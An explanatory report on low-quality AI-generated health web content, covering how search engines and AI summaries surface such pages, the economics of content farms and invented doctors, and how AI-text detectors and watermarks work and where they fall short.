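# Low-quality AI-generated content and the search for health information

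## How people look up health information, and what counts as low-quality AI content

Low-quality AI content is text written by a language model and put online with little or no human checking, and it contains errors, filler or unsupported claims. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce fluent text by training on very large amounts of it. In health, such content includes web articles about symptoms, medicines, diets and supplements. People find these articles through search engines. AI systems that search the web also retrieve them, and can pass on their contents to readers who never see the articles.

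"Does magnesium help sleep?" is an ordinary health question. Magnesium is a mineral sold as a supplement, and it became popular on social media as an ingredient of a "sleepy girl mocktail". In January 2024, the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), a US federal agency, stated on its *In the News* page on magnesium that too little rigorous research exists to tell whether the supplement works. One review it cites covered three studies with 151 participants and suggested that older adults with insomnia fell asleep sooner with magnesium, but the reviewers rated the studies as low in quality.

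In a larger, more recent trial, *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) assigned 155 adults in Germany to either 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo. After four weeks, the average score on a standard insomnia questionnaire had fallen by 3.9 points with magnesium and 2.3 points with the placebo. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the researchers call the effect small. Naoki Umeda, a specialist in integrative medicine, calls the evidence "thin" in Cleveland Clinic's *Does magnesium help you sleep*, but acknowledges that some people find the supplement useful. Readers of a sound page would therefore learn that magnesium may help slightly but that nobody has firmly shown this. They would also see NCCIH's warning that high doses cause diarrhoea and cramps, and that extremely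 high ones can stop the heart.

### Where people look

In March 2026 KFF, a US non-profit that researches health policy, reported that 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from doctors in the past year, 68% from search engines, 32% from AI chatbots and 29% from social media. KFF points out that search engines may also show AI summaries, so the 32% leaves out some people who read AI text.

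In KFF's June 2026 poll, which surveyed 2,480 adults in May, 29% reported using AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The figure for social media was 31%, a difference within the 3-point margin of error. Most adults still use neither often, and 71% use AI for health information occasionally or never. In the June poll, 60% of adults reported at least some use of social media for health information, about twice the share that reported any use in the past year in the March poll, so the wording of the question evidently matters a good deal. The rise from 17% to 29% is more reliable than any comparison between the March and June polls.

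People also combine these tools. In 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people search on Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa, and asked them to think aloud (*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, 2025). Everyone looked up whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, and then a question of their own. Participants frequently skipped Google's AI summary and scrolled to the links, yet many used ChatGPT because it was quick and clear, even though they doubted its sources. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are, and Google was still introducing its summaries at the time.

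### From a question to a page of links

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a question. Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* (2025) divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving.

Crawling means finding and downloading pages. The web has no central register, so Google's software discovers new pages mainly by following links from pages it already has or by reading lists that site owners submit. A program called Googlebot then downloads the text, images and videos. It skips some pages, such as those that a site owner has blocked it from crawling.

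Google's software next indexes each page by analysing its text and title and storing the results in a very large database, the index. It also groups pages with similar content and picks one, the "canonical" page, to represent the group. A word-for-word copy of a magnesium article therefore has a poor chance of getting its own place in the index, but Google may treat a reworded version as new. Google does not promise to index every page, and it gives low quality as one reason for leaving a page out.

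The last stage, serving, is the only one that involves the person with the question. Google's software searches the index for pages that match "does magnesium help sleep?" and ranks them by estimated quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's location, language and device. Site owners cannot pay for a higher rank. The ranked links are called organic results, to distinguish them from the advertisements that may appear around them.

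*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) explains that search engines rank pages by estimating how likely each one is to satisfy the person searching, using signals such as the words on the page and the behaviour of earlier users. These estimates can be wrong about medicine. The order of results still matters a great deal because few people look far down the list. The paper reports that fewer than 3% of queries on Bing led anyone to the second page of results.

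### From a question to a written answer

Google may place an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model with links to supporting pages, above the organic results. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an overview appears only when Google's systems determine that it would add to the ordinary results, and often none appears. To be linked, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. Google's *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* adds that the site's settings must permit the page's use in AI features. The overviews depend for quality on the same ranking and spam-blocking systems as the rest of Google Search, so a bad magnesium article that gets past those systems can also be used in an overview.

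Chatbots that search the web work in much the same way but dispense with the list of links. The method behind both is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In outline:

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries. Google's term for sending out several at once is "query fan-out". Its own example starts from a lawn full of weeds and produces queries such as "best herbicides for lawns". The magnesium question might produce "magnesium dose for sleep" and "magnesium side effects".
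2. A search engine returns pages for each query.
3. The system places text from some of those pages in the model's input, next to the original question.
4. The model writes an answer from that input, usually with links to some of the pages.

Without web search, a chatbot has only what its model learned in training. A model whose training data ended in 2024 could not report the 2025 magnesium trial. Web search fills that gap, but *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cautions that drawing on many sources does not ensure that reliable medical evidence comes first.

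Someone with ten links can notice that a federal agency and a supplement shop disagree about magnesium, but the disagreement may not show in a written answer, where the model has already merged the two sources. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of people who put health questions to such systems. The most frequent attraction was clear presentation, reported in 11 studies. The most frequent obstacle was doubt about credibility, reported in 13, particularly where citations were missing or hard to interpret.

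### Authorship and accuracy

The popular word for low-quality AI text is "slop", and people use it loosely. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to pin it down by asking 19 people who work in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define it. They sorted the replies under three headings:

- Information utility: whether the text has enough substance for its length, and whether it is relevant to the question.
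- Information quality: whether the text is factually right, and whether it is biased.
- Style quality: repetitive or formulaic structure, poor coherence and an unsuitable tone.

Only 7 of the 19 mentioned factual errors, while 9 mentioned irrelevance. A 1,500-word article on magnesium that said almost nothing could therefore be slop in this sense even if it contained no false statements.

The researchers then had three professional copy-editors mark up news articles and short answers to search queries. The editors agreed on whether a text was slop about as often as chance would predict. Their pairwise scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ran from −0.12 to 0.11. They agreed much more on where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's, and agreement on the presence of factual errors was fairly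 high. In the short answers, which are closer to what a health search returns, factual errors and poor structure were the best predictors of the slop label. Language models could not replace the editors. GPT-5, given the same written guide, labelled 8% of the texts as slop, while the humans labelled about a third.

Shaib and colleagues also point out that human writing can read as slop and that plenty of AI text does not. Whether a person or an AI wrote a page is a separate question from whether the page is accurate. Of the examples below, only NCCIH's page is real.

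| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | NCCIH's page, which explains that the research is too weak to settle whether magnesium improves sleep | A wellness blogger's post that promises magnesium will cure insomnia within a week |
| **AI author** | A model-written article that reports the small trials correctly and warns about high doses | A model-written article that cites a trial nobody ran and recommends a dangerous dose |

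From here on, "AI-generated page" means any page in the bottom row. "Low-quality AI content" means the pages in the bottom right cell and the pages in the bottom left cell that are accurate but empty.

Most studies of AI text on the web measure only whether AI wrote a page, largely for practical reasons. Software can estimate the authorship of thousands of pages in an afternoon, whereas someone with medical knowledge has to check health claims against the evidence one at a time. But authorship is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) had a small language model compile articles from Google's top results and used another language model to check them. It judged 66.8% of the compiled articles to be correct, against 51.7% of the original pages. When they had the small model write deliberately misleading articles, the figure dropped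 to 38.4%. These percentages do not carry over to health advice, because the queries were general and a language model judged the answers, but they do show that a page cannot be assumed wrong because AI wrote it.

### Data voids and contamination rates

The damage a bad page can do depends partly on what other pages are available. Golebiewski and boyd use the term "data void" for search terms where the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Their clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. In 2018, a search for the name brought up mostly pages that weather and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages containing the name and did a little work to make them rank well could fairly easily have reached the first page of results.

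Government agencies, hospitals and researchers have all written about magnesium, so the magnesium question is not a data void. A question about a supplement that went on sale last month probably is, and so is one about an unusual pairing of a supplement with a rarely prescribed medicine. New slang can also create a void, because doctors have not yet published anything that uses a phrase like "sleepy girl mocktail" when it first spreads. Query fan-out may lead into voids too, because it turns a broad question with many good pages into several narrow ones that the reader never typed, some of which have hardly any. Golebiewski and boyd doubt that deleting bad pages is enough, since new ones can take their place, and they argue that someone has to supply good material instead.

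Estimates of how far AI-generated pages have spread depend on where you count them. Yu and colleagues defined three rates for an experiment on search ranking. Suppose the web held just ten pages about magnesium and sleep, and AI had written four of them.

- Pool contamination is the AI-generated share of all the available pages: four out of ten, or 40%.
- Exposure contamination is the AI-generated share of the top results. If the search engine shows five of the ten pages, and three of those are AI-generated, the rate is 60%.
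- Citation contamination is the AI-generated share of the sources that a written answer cites. If a chatbot receives those five pages and cites three, only one of them AI-generated, the rate is 33%.

The same ten pages give three different figures. Ranking raises the rate from 40% to 60%, and the model's choice of sources lowers it to 33%. Different choices could just as easily move the rates the opposite way, so a survey of what exists on the web cannot show what a searcher sees or what a chatbot cites. None of the three rates measures accuracy, since the one AI-generated page that the chatbot cites could be the careful summary of the trials or the one with the dangerous dose.

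## Why cheap AI health pages are profitable to publish

An article about magnesium and sleep can earn money when readers see an advertisement or buy something, whether or not it is accurate. Language models have made the writing almost free, so an article now needs far fewer readers to pay for itself.

The business usually runs like this:

1. The operator chooses keywords, the phrases that people type into a search engine. Marketing software estimates how many searches each phrase gets and how strong the competing pages are. Data voids attract operators because a new page faces little competition there, even if each phrase gets few searches.
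2. A language model writes an article for each phrase.
3. The operator publishes the articles, often under the name of an invented author with invented qualifications.
4. Some of the pages rank well enough for people to find them. Operators can improve the odds by getting other sites to link to theirs, or by buying a site that already has readers.
5. Visitors bring in money through advertisements, commissions or sales of the operator's own products.

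Most of the advertisements come through programmatic advertising. When someone opens a page, the site offers its advertising space in an automatic auction, and software acting for brands bids on it within a fraction of a second. Brands often specify the kind of reader they want to reach rather than a particular site. Sites can also earn affiliate commissions, which shops pay for each sale made through the site's links.

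### The break-even point

The profit from one page is:

profit = (visits × advertising revenue per visit) + (sales × commission per sale) − cost

An operator who sells a product of their own earns the profit margin on it in place of the commission.

Suppose, for illustration, that a page has no affiliate links and earns $10 in advertising per thousand visits, or one cent a visit. Suppose also that an article costs $300 from a human writer and $0.50 from an AI.

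| | Human article | AI article |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one article | $300 | $0.50 |
| Visits needed to break even | 30,000 | 50 |
| Cost of 40 articles | $12,000 | $20 |
| Visits needed to repay all 40 | 1,200,000 | 2,000 |

A single AI article that reaches 2,000 visits earns $20, which covers the cost of a batch of 40, even if nobody opens the other 39. Forty human articles with the same readership would lose $11,980. An operator can therefore keep publishing AI-generated pages that rank badly on average, as long as a few do well. The example leaves out web hosting and the operator's time, but these add little to the cost of each page on a site with thousands of pages.

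Checking the text adds a cost to every page, because someone has to read each one. If a pharmacist charged $60 to check the magnesium article against the evidence, its cost would rise from $0.50 to $60.50 and its break-even point from 50 visits to 6,050. Greater accuracy would not increase the page's income unless errors were driving readers away or lowering its rank, so an operator who cares only about profit has little reason to pay the pharmacist.

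The arithmetic also holds only if each page succeeds or fails separately. If a search engine removes the whole site from its results, all 40 pages fail together, which threatens the business far more than a low average rank does.

### Advertising and the content farms

The best-known count of content farms comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its data to advertisers and technology firms. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that it had identified 3,006 "AI Content Farms". The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. A site has to meet three criteria:

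- A detection tool from the company Pangram Labs finds that AI produced a substantial portion of the content.
- The site does not clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume that people wrote the articles.

NewsGuard's analysts then review the sites the software flags, to remove false positives. The company's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), adds a fourth criterion: strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in the articles. This brings the definition closer to low-quality AI content, because without it a site that hid its use of AI could qualify even if an editor checked every article. Neither list of criteria requires the articles to be wrong.

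The tracker's most recent available update, from 17 March 2026, gives the same total. Extrapolating at 300 to 500 new sites a month gives roughly 5,600 to 7,300 sites by the start of December. The monthly rate may partly reflect better detection, since NewsGuard published it while launching the automated system, which it sells.

A separate count suggests that 3,006 is far too low for the web as a whole. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone by July 2026. Many of their articles were translations or paraphrases of real journalism. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of the sites, an average of 25 or more each. The break-even example would predict this concentration, because another site costs very little once an operator has a system for producing articles.

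Both counts cover news and information sites in general, so they don't show how many content farms specialise in symptoms or supplements, though Sadeghi and colleagues list public health among the subjects of the false claims that start on such sites. Not all the sites exist to make money. NewsGuard links 358 of its 3,006 to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

Large brands pay for some of this without intending to. In October 2025 a content farm called "News 24" falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, which it does not sponsor. NewsGuard found advertisements on the story from Expedia, AT&T, YouTube, Priceline, Hotels.com, Skechers and GoDaddy. In earlier work it had found advertisements from as many as 141 major brands on such sites within two months. These findings do not include how much the sites earned from the advertisements.

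*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, a company that buys established online publications and fills them with AI-generated articles. The reporters counted many thousands of these articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month, which outsiders cannot easily check. At the illustrative rate of $10 per thousand views, that many views would bring in $500,000 a month.

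Its titles included *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*, so health was at most part of its business. In a follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) described invented authors with fraudulent credentials, and many slight variations on the same story at the top of Google News. Publishing variations makes sense when only one has to succeed. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, which made only a generic comment when the reporters first approached it. By 30 September 2026, less than two weeks after the first article, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

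### Commissions on supplements

Commissions can earn a publisher much more than advertisements. *Nutra Affiliate Networks (2024)*, a guide from the trade site Business of Apps, lists commission rates of up to 40% or higher for "nutra" products, the industry's word for supplements and similar goods. A 40% commission on a $30 bottle of magnesium is $12. The page in the example would need 1,200 visits to earn that much from advertising, and $12 would pay for 24 AI articles.

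Promoters of affiliate marketing promise larger sums. Affiliate Marketing Ideas' *New Affiliate Idea* (2026), a newsletter for aspiring affiliates, advertised about $217 for each sale of a weight-loss supplement called CitrusBurn. One such sale would cover the cost of 434 AI articles, and a page that made one sale per 21,700 visits would match the advertising income in the example. But the newsletter uses this figure to recruit affiliates, and it doesn't show what they typically earn. The newsletter teaches them to buy visitors through advertisements on Meta, Google and other platforms, which they would have to pay for out of the $217.

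Affiliates do not need to know anything about health. ClickBank, a marketplace that connects sellers with affiliates, explains in *Health & Fitness Affiliate Marketing* that someone else has already developed the product, written the marketing messages and arranged delivery. The affiliate's job is to bring people to the sales page. Supplements suit this trade because US sellers do not have to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a supplement works before selling it. A source who spoke to the technology news site 404 Media about an operation selling supplements through AI-generated doctors on TikTok gave the same reason, calling supplements "such an unregulated market".

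Affiliates have found ways to reach searchers without building a site. Android Authority's *PSA* (June 2024) reported that affiliates were using fake profiles to post AI-generated medical answers on Quora, a question-and-answer site, and sell products through them. Quora already ranked well on Google, so the answers ranked well too. An operator can also invent a doctor to attract links from respectable sites, and those links help a page rank. Search Engine Land, a search trade publication, described a fictional British GP, created with AI, who advised readers on how to check themselves for early signs of leukaemia and had won mentions and links in national publications.

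Other sellers rely more on social media profiles and videos than on web articles, but their income comes from the same source. The Pravda Association (2026), a Polish fact-checking group, identified at least 30 profiles of fake experts in various European countries who promoted shilajit, a tar-like substance from the Himalayas, as a remedy. The profiles sent people to a shop called Wellness Nest, often through links containing "?ref=", which can tell a shop who referred the customer. The group concluded that the profiles were probably earning commissions, which the company denies. In *Revealed*, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact found videos that imitated real academics and led viewers to the same kind of product.

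### Invented doctors and bought visitors

The largest documented case in health involves Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company whose network sells its own diet apps, supplements and health devices. For *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026), the publication Indicator and six partner newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms and hundreds of articles on sites linked to Kilo. They found more than 70 invented doctors and health experts.

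One advertisement was headlined "Cardiologist Warns: Stop These 3 Habits" but cited a gynaecologist, Dr Miranda Harris. It led to an article on a site called Health Insider, which quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist and carried the byline of another doctor. All four doctors recommended a diet app called Beyond Body, and none of them existed. About eight in ten of the advertisements led to sites that looked like health news outlets, according to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*. More than 3,000 advertisements quoted a "Dr Elizabeth Hartman", who appeared in at least 40 different photographs. Many of these were AI-generated, taken from stock libraries or impossible to verify.

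An invented doctor deceives readers about who is behind a page, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the text. The medical claims have to be checked separately. Advertisements claimed that a device called Pulsetto could help treat symptoms of depression, and promotions for a sound-therapy app called InnerFlo made a similar claim about alcoholism. Silverman reports that medical evidence supports neither claim.

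Kilo's revenue in 2025 was €404.3 million, more than 70% above the previous year. Indicator puts Kilo's marketing costs at €221.5 million, or about 55 cents for every euro of revenue. The cost of writing an article hardly matters compared with that much spending on finding customers.

Indicator's investigation estimates that the advertisements in its sample cost $4.5 million to $7.5 million, and that Meta showed them 443 million times in the EU. If the two figures cover the same showings, Kilo's network paid roughly $10 to $17 per thousand. Only some of the people who see an advertisement click on it, so each visit cost much more than the one cent it earns in the break-even example. A page funded by advertising would lose money buying visitors at that price, so it has to get them free, mostly from search engines. A company that sells subscriptions or supplements can afford to buy visitors,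 so it can reach people even if its pages never rank in search results.

### What AI summaries cost careful publishers

Careful health publishers also depend on visitors, and AI summaries take some of those visitors away. According to Fortune (2025), the US-based Pew Research Center found that 8% of Google users who encountered an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link, half the rate among users who saw no summary. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google shows them only for some searches, and people might have clicked less on those searches anyway.

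Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a Chrome extension that randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The extension sent the third to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the researchers treat its results as exploratory. Data collection ran from 7 January to 10 February 2026, with each person taking part for up to two weeks.

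Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks on organic results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overview the extension had hidden. Searches were 33% more likely to end without a click when the overview was shown. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. A revision in June 2026 put the reduction in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5%, according to the trade site PPC Land.

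People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more, and those without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. In an article for ProMarket, the researchers report no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. This appears to contradict Google's claim that overviews send sites better-quality visits.

The experiment covered all kinds of searches and left out phones, so the fall in visits to health sites could be larger or smaller. A fall of this size could still make an article unprofitable. Suppose a careful publisher pays $300 for the magnesium article and gets 40,000 visits, all from searches that now show an overview. At one cent a visit, the article would have earned $400 before overviews, a profit of $100. A 38% fall leaves 24,800 visits and $248 in income, a loss of $52.

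Content farms lose visits too. Visits to the successful AI page in the earlier example would fall from 2,000 to 1,240, so the operator would need about one success in every 25 articles to break even, instead of one in 40. Overviews could therefore put some farms out of business. But a farm risks only $0.50 on each new attempt and can switch to search phrases for which Google rarely shows an overview. The careful publisher has to risk $300 or spend less on research and checking.

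Overviews had no effect on clicks on sponsored links, so publishers who rely on organic results lose visitors while sellers who advertise on Google do not. The loss was greatest for the three highest-ranked results, the positions that established health publishers compete for. PPC Land also reported steep declines in the search visibility of several well-known medical sites after Google changed its ranking systems in December 2025. Those visibility scores, which came from the search marketing specialist Lily Ray, estimate how prominently a site appears in search results, not how many visits or how much income it has lost.

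Publicly funded sources such as NCCIH do not depend on advertising, so they can keep their pages online with fewer visitors. Losing visitors puts pressure on commercial publishers that fund medical review with advertising revenue.

### Blocklists and consumer protection

Advertisers can refuse to fund content farms. NewsGuard supplies its list to buying platforms such as The Trade Desk, where software can check a site against it before bidding for ad space. This directly reduces the income side of the formula, but the blocking has to be very thorough. If it halved the revenue per visit in the example, an AI article would still need only 100 visits to break even, up from 50. A 90% cut would probably hurt publishers, since the break-even point would rise to 500 visits, and a publisher relying on one successful article in 40 would need it to reach 20,000.

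Blocking on that scale is hard because every brand has to choose to use a list, and new sites appear faster than analysts can easily review them. The lists also depend on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes, and NewsGuard's list was built for news and information sites. Blocklists don't stop operators from earning commissions or selling their own products, which are the main sources of income in the supplement trade.

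Consumer-protection rules apply to those sales. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a case before the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, about a supplement seller called Nature's Boost. The affiliate site top-health-updates.com had promoted the product without disclosing its connection to the seller. The division found that affiliate sites must not make claims the advertiser cannot substantiate. That standard applies whoever wrote the page, but the division relies largely on voluntary compliance, and an anonymous operator with dozens of sites has little reason to cooperate.

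The platforms that carry the advertisements could act faster than any regulator, but their record is poor. Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2024) tracked a campaign that had run for more than two years and used fake endorsements from real doctors to sell supplements in the EU. The research covered 390 products, a fifth of which health authorities had flagged, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. Meta and Google removed advertisements but left most of the accounts behind them active, and a removal does little harm to a seller who can place another advertisement from the same account.

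Within a day or so of the Kilo investigation, the Lithuanian consumer-protection authority said there may be signs of fraud, according to 15min, a Lithuanian news outlet that took part in the investigation. This is an early assessment, not a ruling. Still, action against a company can reach all of its sites and products at once, whereas a blocklist has to list each site separately. Manach found that fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, which suggests that acting against companies could work for content farms too, if authorities can identify the owners.

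None of these measures restores the visits that careful publishers have lost. Stronach reports in *Study* that Google has announced controls over how its AI features use publishers' content, and that it planned to test them in the UK before introducing them elsewhere. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for publishers, objects that the rules give them no way to earn money from AI use of their work. Opting out may not bring readers back either, because Google could still write an overview from other sites' pages. If careful health publishers withdrew and content farms did not, the overview would be based on worse material.

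## What AI-text detectors can and cannot tell

NewsGuard's count of content farms and most studies of AI-generated pages start with a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A detector can mislabel human text as AI, which is a false positive, or AI text as human, which is a false negative. Its sensitivity is the share of AI text it catches, so a detector that misses 2% of AI text has a sensitivity of 98%.

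### How trained classifiers work

Pangram, the detector NewsGuard uses, is a trained classifier: a neural network that learns from labelled examples to tell two kinds of text apart. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company trained an early version:

1. They collected about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to keep AI text out.
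2. For a sample of these, they had language models write a matching text on the same topic and of about the same length. A human restaurant review, for example, got an AI review of the same restaurant with the same star rating. Without the matching, the network might have learned that AI texts were shorter or covered different subjects.
3. They trained the network on these pairs, then ran it on more of the human documents and picked out those it wrongly labelled as AI.
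4. They added these mistakes to the training set, each with a new AI match, and trained the network again. They repeated this until it stopped improving.

The last two steps cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents outside the training set. This kind of classifier gives each text a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a text is labeled as AI-generated. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

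GPTZero, a competing product, also uses a trained network. It sorts documents into Human, AI and Mixed, and scores each sentence (Adam, Cui and colleagues, *GPTZero*, 2026). The Mixed label removes an ambiguity found in detectors with only two labels, where "50% AI" could mean either that AI certainly wrote half the text or that there is an even chance that AI wrote all of it.

Some older detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. AI text tends to be predictable, but so is any human text that appears many times in the model's training data. When *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used one such detector, Binoculars, to look for AI-generated websites, it flagged a site that hosts the Bible. Standard warnings about medicines, which appear almost word for word on thousands of pages, could plausibly cause the same error.

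General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones, the same share as Pangram 4.1. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which has no obvious interest in showing that a general-purpose model can match its detector. Pangram's list price came to $376 per thousand documents, against $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate. At 38 cents a document, a Pangram check costs about three-quarters as much as the $0.50 AI article in the break-even example.

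### Watermarks

Classifiers check text for patterns that a model produces by default, whereas a watermark is a pattern that the model's operator deliberately adds during generation. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a common scheme. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), software uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model then favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone who can reconstruct the lists can check for it by counting the green tokens.

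If half the vocabulary is green for each token, a human-written passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. A count of 150 would be about seven standard deviations higher, which almost never happens by chance. In one test on news articles, the scheme detected 99.8% of AI text with a false positive rate of 1%.

Watermarking works only if whoever runs the model cooperates, as *Detecting the Machine* (2026) points out. Emi and Spero add that several models without watermarks are already free to download. A watermark can therefore show that a particular model wrote a page, but a page without one may still have been written by a model.

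### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, however clever:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC measures how well a detector separates AI text from human text. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much human and AI writing differ. For every possible text, there is a difference between the probability that a human would write it and the probability that the model would. TV is half the sum of these differences, ignoring minus signs. It is 0 if humans and the model write exactly alike, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

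If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Given one text of each kind, even the best possible detector would then rate the human text as more likely to be AI-generated about one time in three.

The formula follows from the rule that, at any threshold, the share of AI text a detector catches cannot exceed its false positive rate plus TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text can catch at most 21% of AI text. Capping this maximum at 100% and averaging it over all false positive rates gives the limit on AUROC.

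Sadasivan and colleagues expect AI-generated text to become harder to detect as models get better at imitating people. In support, they estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote text closer to human writing than smaller versions did. But the difference they estimated, called total variation distance, cannot be measured directly for long texts because there are too many possible texts to count.

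The simpler rule can also be used in reverse, to work out a minimum TV distance from a detector's accuracy. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged almost no human ones, so the TV distance between the two groups must have been at least about 0.97. Models have improved greatly since GPT-2, but their ordinary output is still easy to tell from human writing. The limit could still matter for AI text that someone has edited or asked a model to write in an unusual style, where the distance may be much smaller.

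### Why whole sites are easier to judge than single pages

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but argue that it applies to judging a single sample. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, longer texts or more samples from the same source make detection possible.

If a phrase appears on 60% of AI-generated supplement pages and 40% of human-written ones, and the pages are otherwise indistinguishable, the total variation (TV) distance between the two groups is 0.2. With equal numbers of each, a reader who labels a page AI-generated when it contains the phrase, and human-written otherwise, will be right 60% of the time. If a site's pages are all AI-generated or all human-written, going by the majority of 15 independent pages is right 79% of the time, and going by the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.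 The number of pages needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the distance means checking about four times as many pages.

Pages on one site are not independent, because they share topics and templates. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent texts and found that detection remains possible but takes more samples. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

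He and Govindan applied the idea to websites. They replaced the main text of pages on 1,172 real sites with AI text, and used 10,000 sites from 2014 as examples of human writing. When they judged each site by one page, they missed 15.2% of the AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human ones. With 15 pages per site, the rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%, and were no higher than this in nine out of ten repeated trials. Without filters to remove short pages, lists and repeated text, they missed 13.7% of the AI sites.

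This approach suits content farms, where one operator may use the same system to produce thousands of articles. It doesn't help with a single AI-generated answer on Quora, or with a hospital that publishes a few AI-generated articles among many human ones. He and Govindan's method also doesn't classify sites with fewer than 15 suitable pages. The free detector they used often misses text from the newest models, and they estimate that a commercial one would cost over 300 times as much.

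### Error rates in recent tests

Pangram's measured error rates depend heavily on the texts in the test. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, tested Pangram on articles that three language models wrote from short summaries of real ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used blogging, fiction and scientific writing by established authors, along with AI passages in the same genres. Some of the AI passages came from a plain request and others from a request to imitate a particular author. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram on a curated set of texts, then on articles from seven sites that journalists had reported as AI-run.

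| Test of Pangram | Human texts | AI texts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 15,700 web articles dated before ChatGPT | 6,000 articles | 1.84% | 1.40% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 English documents | Fully AI-written documents from public datasets | 0% | About 3% |
| Epoch AI, plain request | 495 passages | 297 passages | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitation | The same 495 | 297 passages | 0% | 10% |
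| Allaham and Diakopoulos, curated | 200 texts | 200 texts | 0% | 0% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, reported sites | None | 105 articles | Not measured | 31.4% |

Other leading commercial detectors did about as well on Graphite's articles. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.36% of the human articles and missed 0.07% of the AI ones, while Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1.84% and missed 1.97%. Free tools can be far worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detectors labelled up to 78% of human text as AI. Chicago Booth reports that even the commercial detectors in that study were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

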